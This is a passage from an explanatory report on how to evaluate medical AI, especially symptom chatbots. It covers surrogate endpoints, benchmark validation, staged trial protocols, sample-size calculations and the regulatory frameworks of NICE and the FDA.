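Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with synthetic data on 603 patients, modelled on a trial of the drug panitumumab for advanced bowel cancer. The test detects mutations in the KRAS gene, which help predict whether the drug will work.

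| What doctors know without the test | Treatment changes for | Average gain in survival | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual | 52% | 12.6 days | −8.1 to 33.3 |
| Age, region and general fitness | 21% | 8.2 days | −4.6 to 21.1 |

Both intervals include zero, so the test may not extend survival. The estimated gain was smaller when doctors knew more about the patient, because the test then changed fewer treatments. Yet the KRAS result was much more informative when doctors knew more, as measured by explanatory effectiveness. A result that adds more information about a treatment's effects therefore does not necessarily add more to patients' survival.

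An AI system can improve outcomes by providing new information or by helping doctors make better use of the information they already have. Zhang and colleagues separate these effects by comparing four situations. The numbers in this invented example show how many patients out of 1,000 do well.

| | Existing information | With the AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide as they do now | 900 | 905 |
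| Doctors make the best possible decisions | 930 | 950 |

The AI's result would help 5 patients if doctors keep their present habits and 20 if they use it perfectly. Better treatment decisions without the AI would help 30, so a hospital in this position should probably work on those decisions first.

The main estimates by Zhang and colleagues assume the best possible decisions, as in the bottom row, so they may overstate the benefit in real clinics. They also require data in which similar patients received different treatments for reasons unrelated to their likely outcomes. A randomised trial provides such data, but ordinary medical records may not.

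### Accuracy as a surrogate endpoint

Someone who expects a more accurate system to make people healthier is using accuracy as a surrogate endpoint. Medical researchers have learned to be careful with surrogate endpoints. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress to a drug or a placebo. Although the drugs suppressed the extra beats, they more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

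A chatbot can fail in a similar way if an update makes it more persuasive as well as more accurate. Suppose the chatbot in the first example improves from 70% to 75% accuracy, but its new confident style leads users to follow 60% of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. It now helps 13.5 people and harms 10.5, so the net benefit falls from 4.2 to 3.0 despite the higher accuracy score.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed conditions that would rule out such failures. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, review his approach and later ones. Applied to a chatbot, Prentice's conditions are roughly that

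- users who get accurate answers have better outcomes;
- among users whose answers are equally accurate, it makes no difference to their outcomes which chatbot they used;
- any effect on accuracy leads to an effect on outcomes.

The persuasive update fails the second condition because it affects users through its style. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the conditions very demanding and probably unrealistic, but some surrogates seem to meet them. In *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, whether a patient's throat cancer had progressed within two or three years predicted survival at five years, and treatment had no significant further effect on survival. But a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no effect, especially in a small trial.

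Statisticians have since turned to comparisons across many trials. If treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more, the surrogate can help predict the next treatment's effect on the outcome. Weir and Taylor rank this as the best evidence for a surrogate, followed by a correlation among individual patients and then biological plausibility. The case for medical benchmarks rests mostly on something like plausibility. Better answers plausibly lead to better health, but few studies have measured how strong the connection is.

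### What it would take to validate a benchmark

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85. By a standard approximation, meeting this threshold would take about 15 trials if the observed correlation were 0.95, and about 85 if it were 0.90. For a medical benchmark, each trial would have to compare two systems with different scores, and all the trials would have to measure the same health outcome. The trials of medical AI so far have tested very different systems and measured different outcomes, so researchers can't simply pool them.

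Companies that run many experiments on their users may find it easier to estimate how much benefit a score predicts. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, treats each change to an AI product as one trial and compares its effect on the test score with its effect on users. In his main example, a company has records of 200 past changes to a customer support agent, and effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in effects on users. If the company accepts a 10% risk of being wrong, it can release a change that raises the score by at least 2.94 percentage points, or reject one that lowers it by at least 3.02, without a new experiment. Although the score in this example is a fairly good surrogate, 80% of changes fall between these thresholds and still need an experiment with users.

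Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, also tried the method on 183 real comparisons of news headlines. An LLM rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. Differences in these ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks, even after he corrected for measurement noise. This is a harsh test, because a vague headline may attract more clicks than a clear one. But a medical benchmark can have the same problem if it gives thorough answers higher scores but patients benefit more from short ones.

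Measurement errors can hide a good surrogate or make a bad one look good. In the customer support example, noise in the experiments would make the score appear to explain only 24% of the variation instead of 60%. Pooling dissimilar changes can make a score look better than it is. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which the score explains nothing, yet it appears to explain 81% of the variation when he combines them. If an LLM grades the answers and is three percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version, a real improvement of 2 points can look like a loss of 0.25 points.

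A surrogate that works for one use may also fail for another. Weir and Taylor's best category of evidence normally requires trials of the same disease and class of treatment. A surrogate's failure in one group of patients may not apply to other groups either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the heart-rhythm trial's results to patients with quite different heart conditions.

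Drug regulators often accept less evidence than these standards require. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists endpoints that drug developers can discuss using in their trials. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reports that, for 59% of the 37 listed markers they studied, researchers led by Joshua Wallach of Emory University found no meta-analysis of whether effects on the marker predict effects on patients. Weir and Taylor cite an analysis in which trials with surrogate endpoints reported effects 28% to 48% larger, on average, than trials with clinical outcomes. That difference is a reason to hold AI benchmarks to a higher standard than drugs, even if doing so could seem unfair. A developer who relies on a benchmark should at least expect a similar exaggeration.

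### When a score understates the benefit

A less accurate test can help more people if it is faster, cheaper or easier to get. Suppose 100 people have an infection. A laboratory test detects 95 of them, but only 65% return for the result, so about 62 get treatment. A rapid test detects 75, and the clinic treats all 75 before they leave. The rapid test gets more people treated as long as its sensitivity is above 62%.

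Clinics for sexually transmitted infections have seen this advantage. *Beyond behavioural change* cites an Australian study in which 80.9% of people received appropriate treatment with same-day testing, compared with 33.0% with routine testing. In *Evaluating the MedMira Multiplo® Complete Syphilis (TP/nTP) antibody test*, a rapid syphilis test used at a clinic in Ottawa had a sensitivity of 90.1% when measured against laboratory tests, so it missed some infections, but it allowed staff to treat a third of the new cases immediately.

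A chatbot could have the same advantage over a telephone line staffed by nurses. Suppose the nurses are right 80% of the time and the chatbot 70%, and callers follow their advice equally often. From the earlier table, the nurses would help a net 7.8 people per 1,000 callers and the chatbot 4.2. But if only 400 of every 1,000 callers get through to a nurse, the line helps a net 3.1 people. The chatbot then does more good in total, though anyone who can reach a nurse is better off doing so. It may be best to offer the chatbot only to people who can't get through.

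Access also affects how many users would be wrong without the chatbot. If people who can't afford a doctor would be wrong 50% of the time, rather than 30%, the chatbot's net benefit among them is 13.0 per 1,000, about three times its benefit in the original example, with the same accuracy.

Faster results help only if they remove a delay that matters. In LungIMPACT, faster X-ray reports did not lead to faster diagnoses because patients still had to wait for scans. *Assessing the clinical impact and resource use* describes three British sexual health clinics that had planned to use a 30-minute test mainly for patients who might not come back. Failure to return turned out to be a minor problem there, and follow-up made up only 3% of the cost of care, so the faster test had less to improve.

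## Designing a staged evaluation

A developer can find out cheaply whether the symptom chatbot gives bad advice, but finding out whether it makes people healthier may take tens of thousands of participants. It makes sense to run the cheap tests first and recruit patients only for a chatbot that has passed them. Researchers who go straight to a large trial may spend most of their budget discovering a fault that a week of testing would have revealed.

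Evaluators should set each pass mark before they see any results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why a disappointing score is good enough. According to a summary by the law firm Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar rule for medical devices that use generative AI. Companies would specify in advance what they will test, how they will score it, which experts will judge the answers and what result counts as acceptable.

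### A protocol for the symptom chatbot

The numbers in this protocol are illustrative. The right pass marks depend on what the chatbot would replace and how much harm its errors do.

| Stage | Tested on | Compared with | Pass mark | What to repair after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs (tier 1) | 20 emergencies, 150 runs each | A fixed requirement | No run advises staying at home | Settings, safety rules |
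| Written cases (tier 2) | 300 emergencies and 700 other cases | Nurses judging the same cases | Sensitivity clearly above 90%, no more false alarms than the nurses | The model or its instructions |
| Real conversations with the advice hidden (tier 2) | 1,000 callers to a nurse line | The nurses' advice | Right in at least 70% of conversations | The questions the chatbot asks |
| Scenario experiment (tier 3) | 1,250 people per group | Web search | Significantly fewer wrong choices of care | The wording of the advice |
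| Trial of actions (tier 4) | 1,800 people per group, with symptoms of their own | Their usual sources of advice | Significantly fewer people get the wrong level of care | The wording, or access to care |
| Trial of outcomes (tier 5) | 24,100 people per group, with symptoms of their own | Their usual sources of advice | Significantly fewer bad outcomes | The care that follows, or the developer's claims |
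| Staggered release (tier 6) | Whole regions | Regions still waiting | Acceptable cost per QALY, no extra crowding | The price, or how readily the chatbot sends people to hospital |

The first stage needs many runs because a dangerous fault may be rare. If the chatbot gives bad advice about a particular emergency in one run out of 50, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is about 18% in ten runs and about 95% in 150 runs.

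The chatbot has to recognise about 94% of 300 written emergencies before evaluators can be confident that its true sensitivity is above 90%. If it doesn't tell anyone in the 300 cases to stay at home, the true rate of that error is probably below 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after no errors in *n* cases is roughly 3 / *n*. The cases should contain only what a patient could know at that point. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a sepsis case that reveals the diagnosis by mentioning antibiotics.

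A chatbot can't run in shadow mode, as imaging software can, because it has to talk to someone. Instead, it could interview people who call a nurse line and keep its advice hidden, while a nurse who hasn't seen the interview advises them as usual. Callers with obvious emergencies would go straight to the nurse. A panel of doctors would later judge both pieces of advice. Evaluators should include every consecutive caller so that they don't leave out people with vague complaints. A chatbot that does well on written cases but fails this test probably isn't asking the right questions.

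Evaluators should keep the conversations from the scenario experiment, as the Oxford researchers did. If the chatbot gave the right advice and the user chose something else, the wording is probably at fault. More forceful wording may not fix the problem, though, and evaluators have to measure over-reliance again after any change in style.

For the trial of actions, researchers could randomly assign people when they open the app with a new symptom. Half would get the chatbot, and the others would get a link to official health advice and the number of a nurse line. Researchers could call participants on days 3 and 14, as in the Kenyan trial. They should also ask people who ignored the advice why, because rewriting it won't help if most of them couldn't get an appointment.

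An outcome trial tests the chatbot together with the care that follows it. Bossuyt, a clinical epidemiologist, concludes that trials of diagnostic tests should specify in advance how doctors will act on each test result. Researchers who study a public chatbot can't tell every hospital what to do, but they can record what the hospitals did. Without that record, they won't know whether a disappointing trial result came from the advice or from the treatment.

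### How many people a trial needs

To compare the share of people with a bad result in two equal groups, researchers need approximately

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is the share without the system and *p*₂ the share with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

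| Endpoint | Without AI | With AI | People per group if researchers randomise patients | People per group if they randomise clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 30% | 25% | 1,250 | 2,400 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,800 |
| Serious events | 0.4% | 0.3% | 55,000 | 106,000 |

The required sample size grows quickly as the difference between groups shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. If four people in 1,000 have a serious event, even a very effective system that prevents a quarter of these events makes a difference of only one person per 1,000. Researchers also have to allow for people they lose track of. If 20% don't respond at follow-up, each group has to be 25% larger.

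The last column applies when researchers randomise clinicians, as in the Kenyan trial. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 100 patients of one clinician provide less information than 100 patients of different clinicians. To correct for this, researchers multiply the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. The table assumes an ICC of 0.01 and 94 patients per clinician, which was the average in Kenya, so the sample size almost doubles.

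A longer trial only partly solves this problem. With an ICC of 0.01, even an unlimited number of patients from one clinician provides no more information than 100 unrelated patients. To detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would therefore need at least 108 clinicians per group. The Kenyan trial had about 50, which on these assumptions would have been enough to detect the halving it was designed for.

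Researchers can randomise a chatbot's users individually, but a trial of health outcomes needs many more participants than a trial of decisions. In the worked example of 1,000 users, the chatbot reduced wrong decisions from 300 to 258. Because 10% of wrong decisions damaged the user's health, the number of people harmed fell from 30 to 25.8. Detecting the reduction in wrong decisions would take about 1,800 people per group, while detecting the reduction in harm would take about 24,100. Most participants in the larger trial would add little information, because the chatbot would not have changed what they did.

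Bossuyt points out that trials of medical tests have the same weakness, since only patients whose results would differ between the two tests can produce a difference between the groups. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, examine a more efficient design, where researchers give everyone both tests and follow up only those with conflicting results. For the chatbot, researchers could ask each user what they plan to do, have the chatbot assess the symptoms, and randomise only users whose plan conflicts with its advice, showing the advice to half of them.

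In the worked example, the advice conflicts with the plans of 420 out of 1,000 users. Of those 420, 5% come to harm without the advice and 4% come to harm with it. Detecting that difference takes about 6,700 people per group.

| | Everyone randomised | Only users whose plan conflicts with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 48,300 | 32,100 |
| People followed up | 48,300 | 13,500 |

The saving depends on how often the advice conflicts with users' plans, which researchers may not know in advance. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* develops a way to adjust the size of a trial of this kind while it is running.

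This design has an ethical problem, because researchers would know that the chatbot had flagged a possible heart attack in people who planned to go to bed, and would hide the warning from half of them. They could reasonably use the design only for less urgent disagreements, such as whether to see a doctor tomorrow or wait a week. It also would not measure any benefit to people whose plan the chatbot confirms, who might go to hospital sooner as a result.

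### When accuracy evidence is enough

In 2006 Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes described when researchers can evaluate a new test without a trial of patients' outcomes. In Bossuyt's summary, accuracy studies are enough if the new test is about as sensitive as the old one and is either safer or more specific. Doctors then treat much the same patients as before, with less risk from the test or fewer false alarms, and earlier trials have shown whether the treatment works.

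A more sensitive test is harder to judge because it finds extra cases, which may be milder or respond differently to treatment. Patients in the earlier treatment trials had all tested positive on the old test. Researchers can still rely on those trials if they show that the new test finds the same kinds of disease, or that treatment works equally well across the whole range of disease. CA125 testing did not meet a similar condition, because evidence that chemotherapy helps women with symptoms couldn't show that starting it earlier would help.

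Linked evidence combines evidence about a test's accuracy with evidence about the treatment. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, accepts it for software. According to NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated 2022), accuracy alone does not show that a diagnostic tool is clinically useful. A company may need to link its accuracy results to existing studies of what happens to patients after diagnosis, and those studies can be about other technologies.

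Researchers can also start one step later in the chain, by studying how a test changes treatment. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, explain that such studies are informative only if the change in treatment is a valid surrogate for benefit to patients. If a company claims that its test helps by finding more cases, Staub and colleagues want a study that compares the accuracy of the new and existing tests, and evidence that treating the extra patients does more good than harm. That includes showing that the extra patients' disease would have been a serious risk without treatment.

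The same chatbot could meet these conditions in one role and fail them in another.

| Condition | Chatbot replaces a nurse line | General chatbot that people use at home |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises emergencies about as often as the current method | Evaluators can test this on the same callers | There is no single current method: some users would search the web, others would ask a relative |
| It is safer or raises fewer false alarms | Evaluators can test this on the same callers | Depends on how many users would have gone to hospital anyway |
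| People respond to its advice as they do now | Needs a trial of actions | Nobody knows, and it probably varies by user |
| Treatment works equally well for any extra patients | Matters only if it is more sensitive than the nurses | Plausible for a few conditions, unknown for most |

The third condition does not appear in Bossuyt's summary, presumably because a doctor who orders a test normally acts on the result. A developer can't assume that users will act on a chatbot's advice, because a caller may follow a nurse's advice but ignore the same words on a screen. So even in the nurse line's case, a developer could skip the outcome trial but would still need the trial of actions.

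A general chatbot fails several of the conditions, so accuracy evidence is not enough to show that it improves health overall, though it may be enough for some uses. Suppose a randomised trial showed that people with a heart attack reached hospital sooner if they had the chatbot. Since earlier treatment of a blocked artery is known to help, researchers wouldn't need to count deaths to conclude that these users benefited. They would still have to weigh that benefit against the harm from false alarms. For a vague complaint such as tiredness, which has many causes and often no treatment, researchers couldn't infer a benefit this way. A developer would need an outcome trial or would have to make a more modest claim.

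### Models that change before a trial ends

All of this takes time, and the public may be using newer models by the end of a trial, as happened with the Oxford trial. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, complains in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that a study before release captures only one version, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, writing for businesses that include device makers and model developers, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

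Delay does real harm if the chatbot works. If a million people a month would use the chatbot in the worked example, each month of waiting would deprive a net 4,200 people of a benefit. But if 90% of users would have made the right decision unaided, the same chatbot would harm a net 4,600 people a month. A developer can't tell from the accuracy score which case applies. The objection is also weaker for general assistants, which millions of people already use for health questions, because a trial doesn't have to delay a product that is already available.

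A trial can stay relevant by letting new versions join it. Researchers used this approach, called a platform trial, to test several COVID-19 treatments against a shared control group. A chatbot trial would keep enrolling control participants throughout and compare each version only with those who joined in the same months, since a flu season or a news story can change how people seek care. The trial would estimate the effect of offering the product, updates included, but would be less precise about any one version. If each group had 24,100 people and four versions were used in turn, the trial could reliably detect a single version's effect only if harm fell from 3.0% to at most about 2.2%, roughly twice the smallest fall it could detect for the product overall.

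Another answer is to use process measures, which need far fewer people. The trial of actions takes 1,800 people per group and could finish in weeks. But *Systematic review of the effects of care*, which covers trials of rules that help doctors diagnose patients, cites an analysis of many randomised trials of tests. In that analysis, a test's effects on later investigations and treatments did not correlate with its effects on patients' outcomes. This is a serious reason to doubt process measures in general, but a weaker one when the process is a treatment already known to work.

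A developer can also release the chatbot immediately to most people, chosen at random, and have the rest wait. If nine out of ten people get access immediately, a trial can detect the same fall in harm with about 127,700 people using the chatbot and 14,200 waiting. The developer of a popular product could recruit that many people quickly.

Many people who are offered a chatbot don't use it, which weakens this design. If only half of them do, the difference between the groups halves and the trial has to be four times as large. In the Chinese hospital experiment, 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, and at that rate the trial would have to be about 35 times as large. Developers can avoid most of this problem by randomising people when they ask a health question, not when they install the app. They can't stop people in the control group from asking a rival chatbot, although that may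 be a realistic comparator by now.

Finally, evaluators don't have to repeat every stage after every update.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New servers | Tier 1 |
| New model that gives similar advice in a similar style | Tiers 1 and 2, including real conversations |
| Longer, shorter or more confident answers | Tiers 3 and 4, with both reliance rates |
| The chatbot sends people to hospital more readily | Tiers 2, 4 and 6 |
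| The chatbot starts booking appointments itself | All tiers |

Comparing two versions on the same cases takes far fewer cases than testing each on different cases. Suppose the old version is right in 80% of 1,000 cases and the new one in 82%. They give different answers in 60 cases, of which the new version gets 40 right and the old one 20. McNemar's test, which McKinney and colleagues list for paired comparisons, uses only those 60 cases and gives a p-value of about 0.01. With different cases for each version, evaluators would need about 6,000 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the same improvement.

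This approach depends on knowing that something has changed. A company that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model may not control when that model is updated. Innolitics, a consultancy, reports that the FDA has asked for advice on this problem. The consultancy had earlier suggested rerunning a fixed test every night, but that would cover only tiers 1 and 2.

The FDA is also considering a more general trade, in which it would accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the monitoring the FDA has in mind: repeated benchmarks, clinicians' reviews of a sample of conversations, and checks for declining performance. She adds that the FDA has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. All three kinds of monitoring assess the chatbot's output, so they too provide evidence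 only up to tier 2. The trade would be much better if companies had to randomise access during monitoring, because that would provide a comparison group.

### Reporting standards and regulators

Three checklists for medical AI list what researchers should include when they publish a study. STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, so it reaches tier 2. It covers details such as where the test cases came from and how researchers set the reference standard.

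DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small, early studies in which clinicians use a system with real patients. Researchers report who the users were, how they used the system, whether they followed its advice, what went wrong, and any changes to the system during the study. These items mainly concern tiers 3 and 4, but they also provide some early evidence about patients' safety. Most of them would still make sense in a study of people using a symptom chatbot at home, although DECIDE-AI was not designed for such users.

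CONSORT-AI (2020) is a checklist for randomised trials. Researchers using it should specify the version of the system, how it dealt with poor input, how its output contributed to decisions, and how they analysed its errors. A trial's endpoint determines its tier, so the checklist can be used for a trial of doctors' diagnoses or one of patients' survival. McKinney and colleagues also recommend TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for studies of language models that emphasises transparency and reporting performance separately for each task.

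None of these checklists sets a pass mark or requires anyone to run a study. A researcher can follow CONSORT-AI fully and still report a trial that was too small to detect any plausible benefit.

NICE's framework comes closer to requiring evidence of benefit, although it is voluntary and applies to products that the NHS might buy. It sorts products into three risk categories, and software that uses a patient's symptoms to guide decisions about care falls in the highest. The company selling it should have at least one high-quality study that supports its claims. This can be an accuracy study, perhaps with linked evidence, instead of a trial of outcomes. NICE accepts less uncertainty when a wrong or late decision could lead to death or lasting disability. That would include many of the decisions a symptom chatbot guides.

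Under the framework, NICE also asks for a successful pilot in the British health system, an agreed plan for measuring changes in performance after updates, and an analysis of the effect on budgets. If the product is a large expense for the buyer, NICE asks for a cost-effectiveness analysis too. A company could therefore have to provide tier 6 evidence about costs while its tier 5 evidence is entirely indirect.

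NICE assesses products for early use while their evidence is still being gathered, and more established products for routine use, as Unwin, Njoroge and colleagues explain in *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*. In January 2026 it conditionally supported eight digital technologies for people with asthma, and their makers have three years to produce enough evidence for full support, as McCarty (2026) reports in *NICE offers conditional endorsement for eight apps for asthma*. This is a sensible response to the drawbacks of delay, provided that someone uses the three years to run a study with a comparison group.

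In the United States, what a company must show depends first on whether its software counts as a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives doctors recommendations does not count as a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support the doctor's judgement without replacing it, and must let the doctor review the basis for its recommendations. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device. The same model could therefore be a device when it advises a patient but not when it advises the patient's doctor. However, the FDA has kept older policies of not enforcing its requirements for some software that counts as a device.

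In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces it, emphasises that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change in policy. The paper's ideas would suit a symptom chatbot fairly well. The amount of evidence needed would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. According to Innolitics, advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high-risk, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the risk. Sending everyone to hospital would also count as a harm.

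Companies would first run benchmarks on the finished product, not just the underlying model. Innolitics lists ten things these could cover, including whether the chatbot recognises emergencies, asks useful follow-up questions and gives consistent answers. Companies would then confirm the results in more realistic settings, using one or more of five methods: tests on past patients' messages, hidden use, conversations with actors, clinicians' reviews of real cases, and prospective studies, which might be randomised. Only prospective studies can reach tier 5, and the FDA does not expect to require them for every product.

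| | What it is | Tier it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Checklist for accuracy studies | 2 |
| DECIDE-AI | Checklist for early studies in live use | 3 and 4, with early safety data |
| CONSORT-AI | Checklist for randomised trials | That of the trial's endpoint |
| NICE framework | Voluntary standards for NHS purchases | 2 with linked evidence, or 5; costs at tier 6 |
| FDA discussion paper | Ideas for future regulation | 1 and 2; up to 5 for some products |

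The FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the paper also doesn't explain which functions of generative AI count as devices. This matters for general assistants because a company that offers one for everyday tasks, and makes no medical claims for it, may not have to give the FDA evidence at any tier, even if millions of people ask it about their chest pain.
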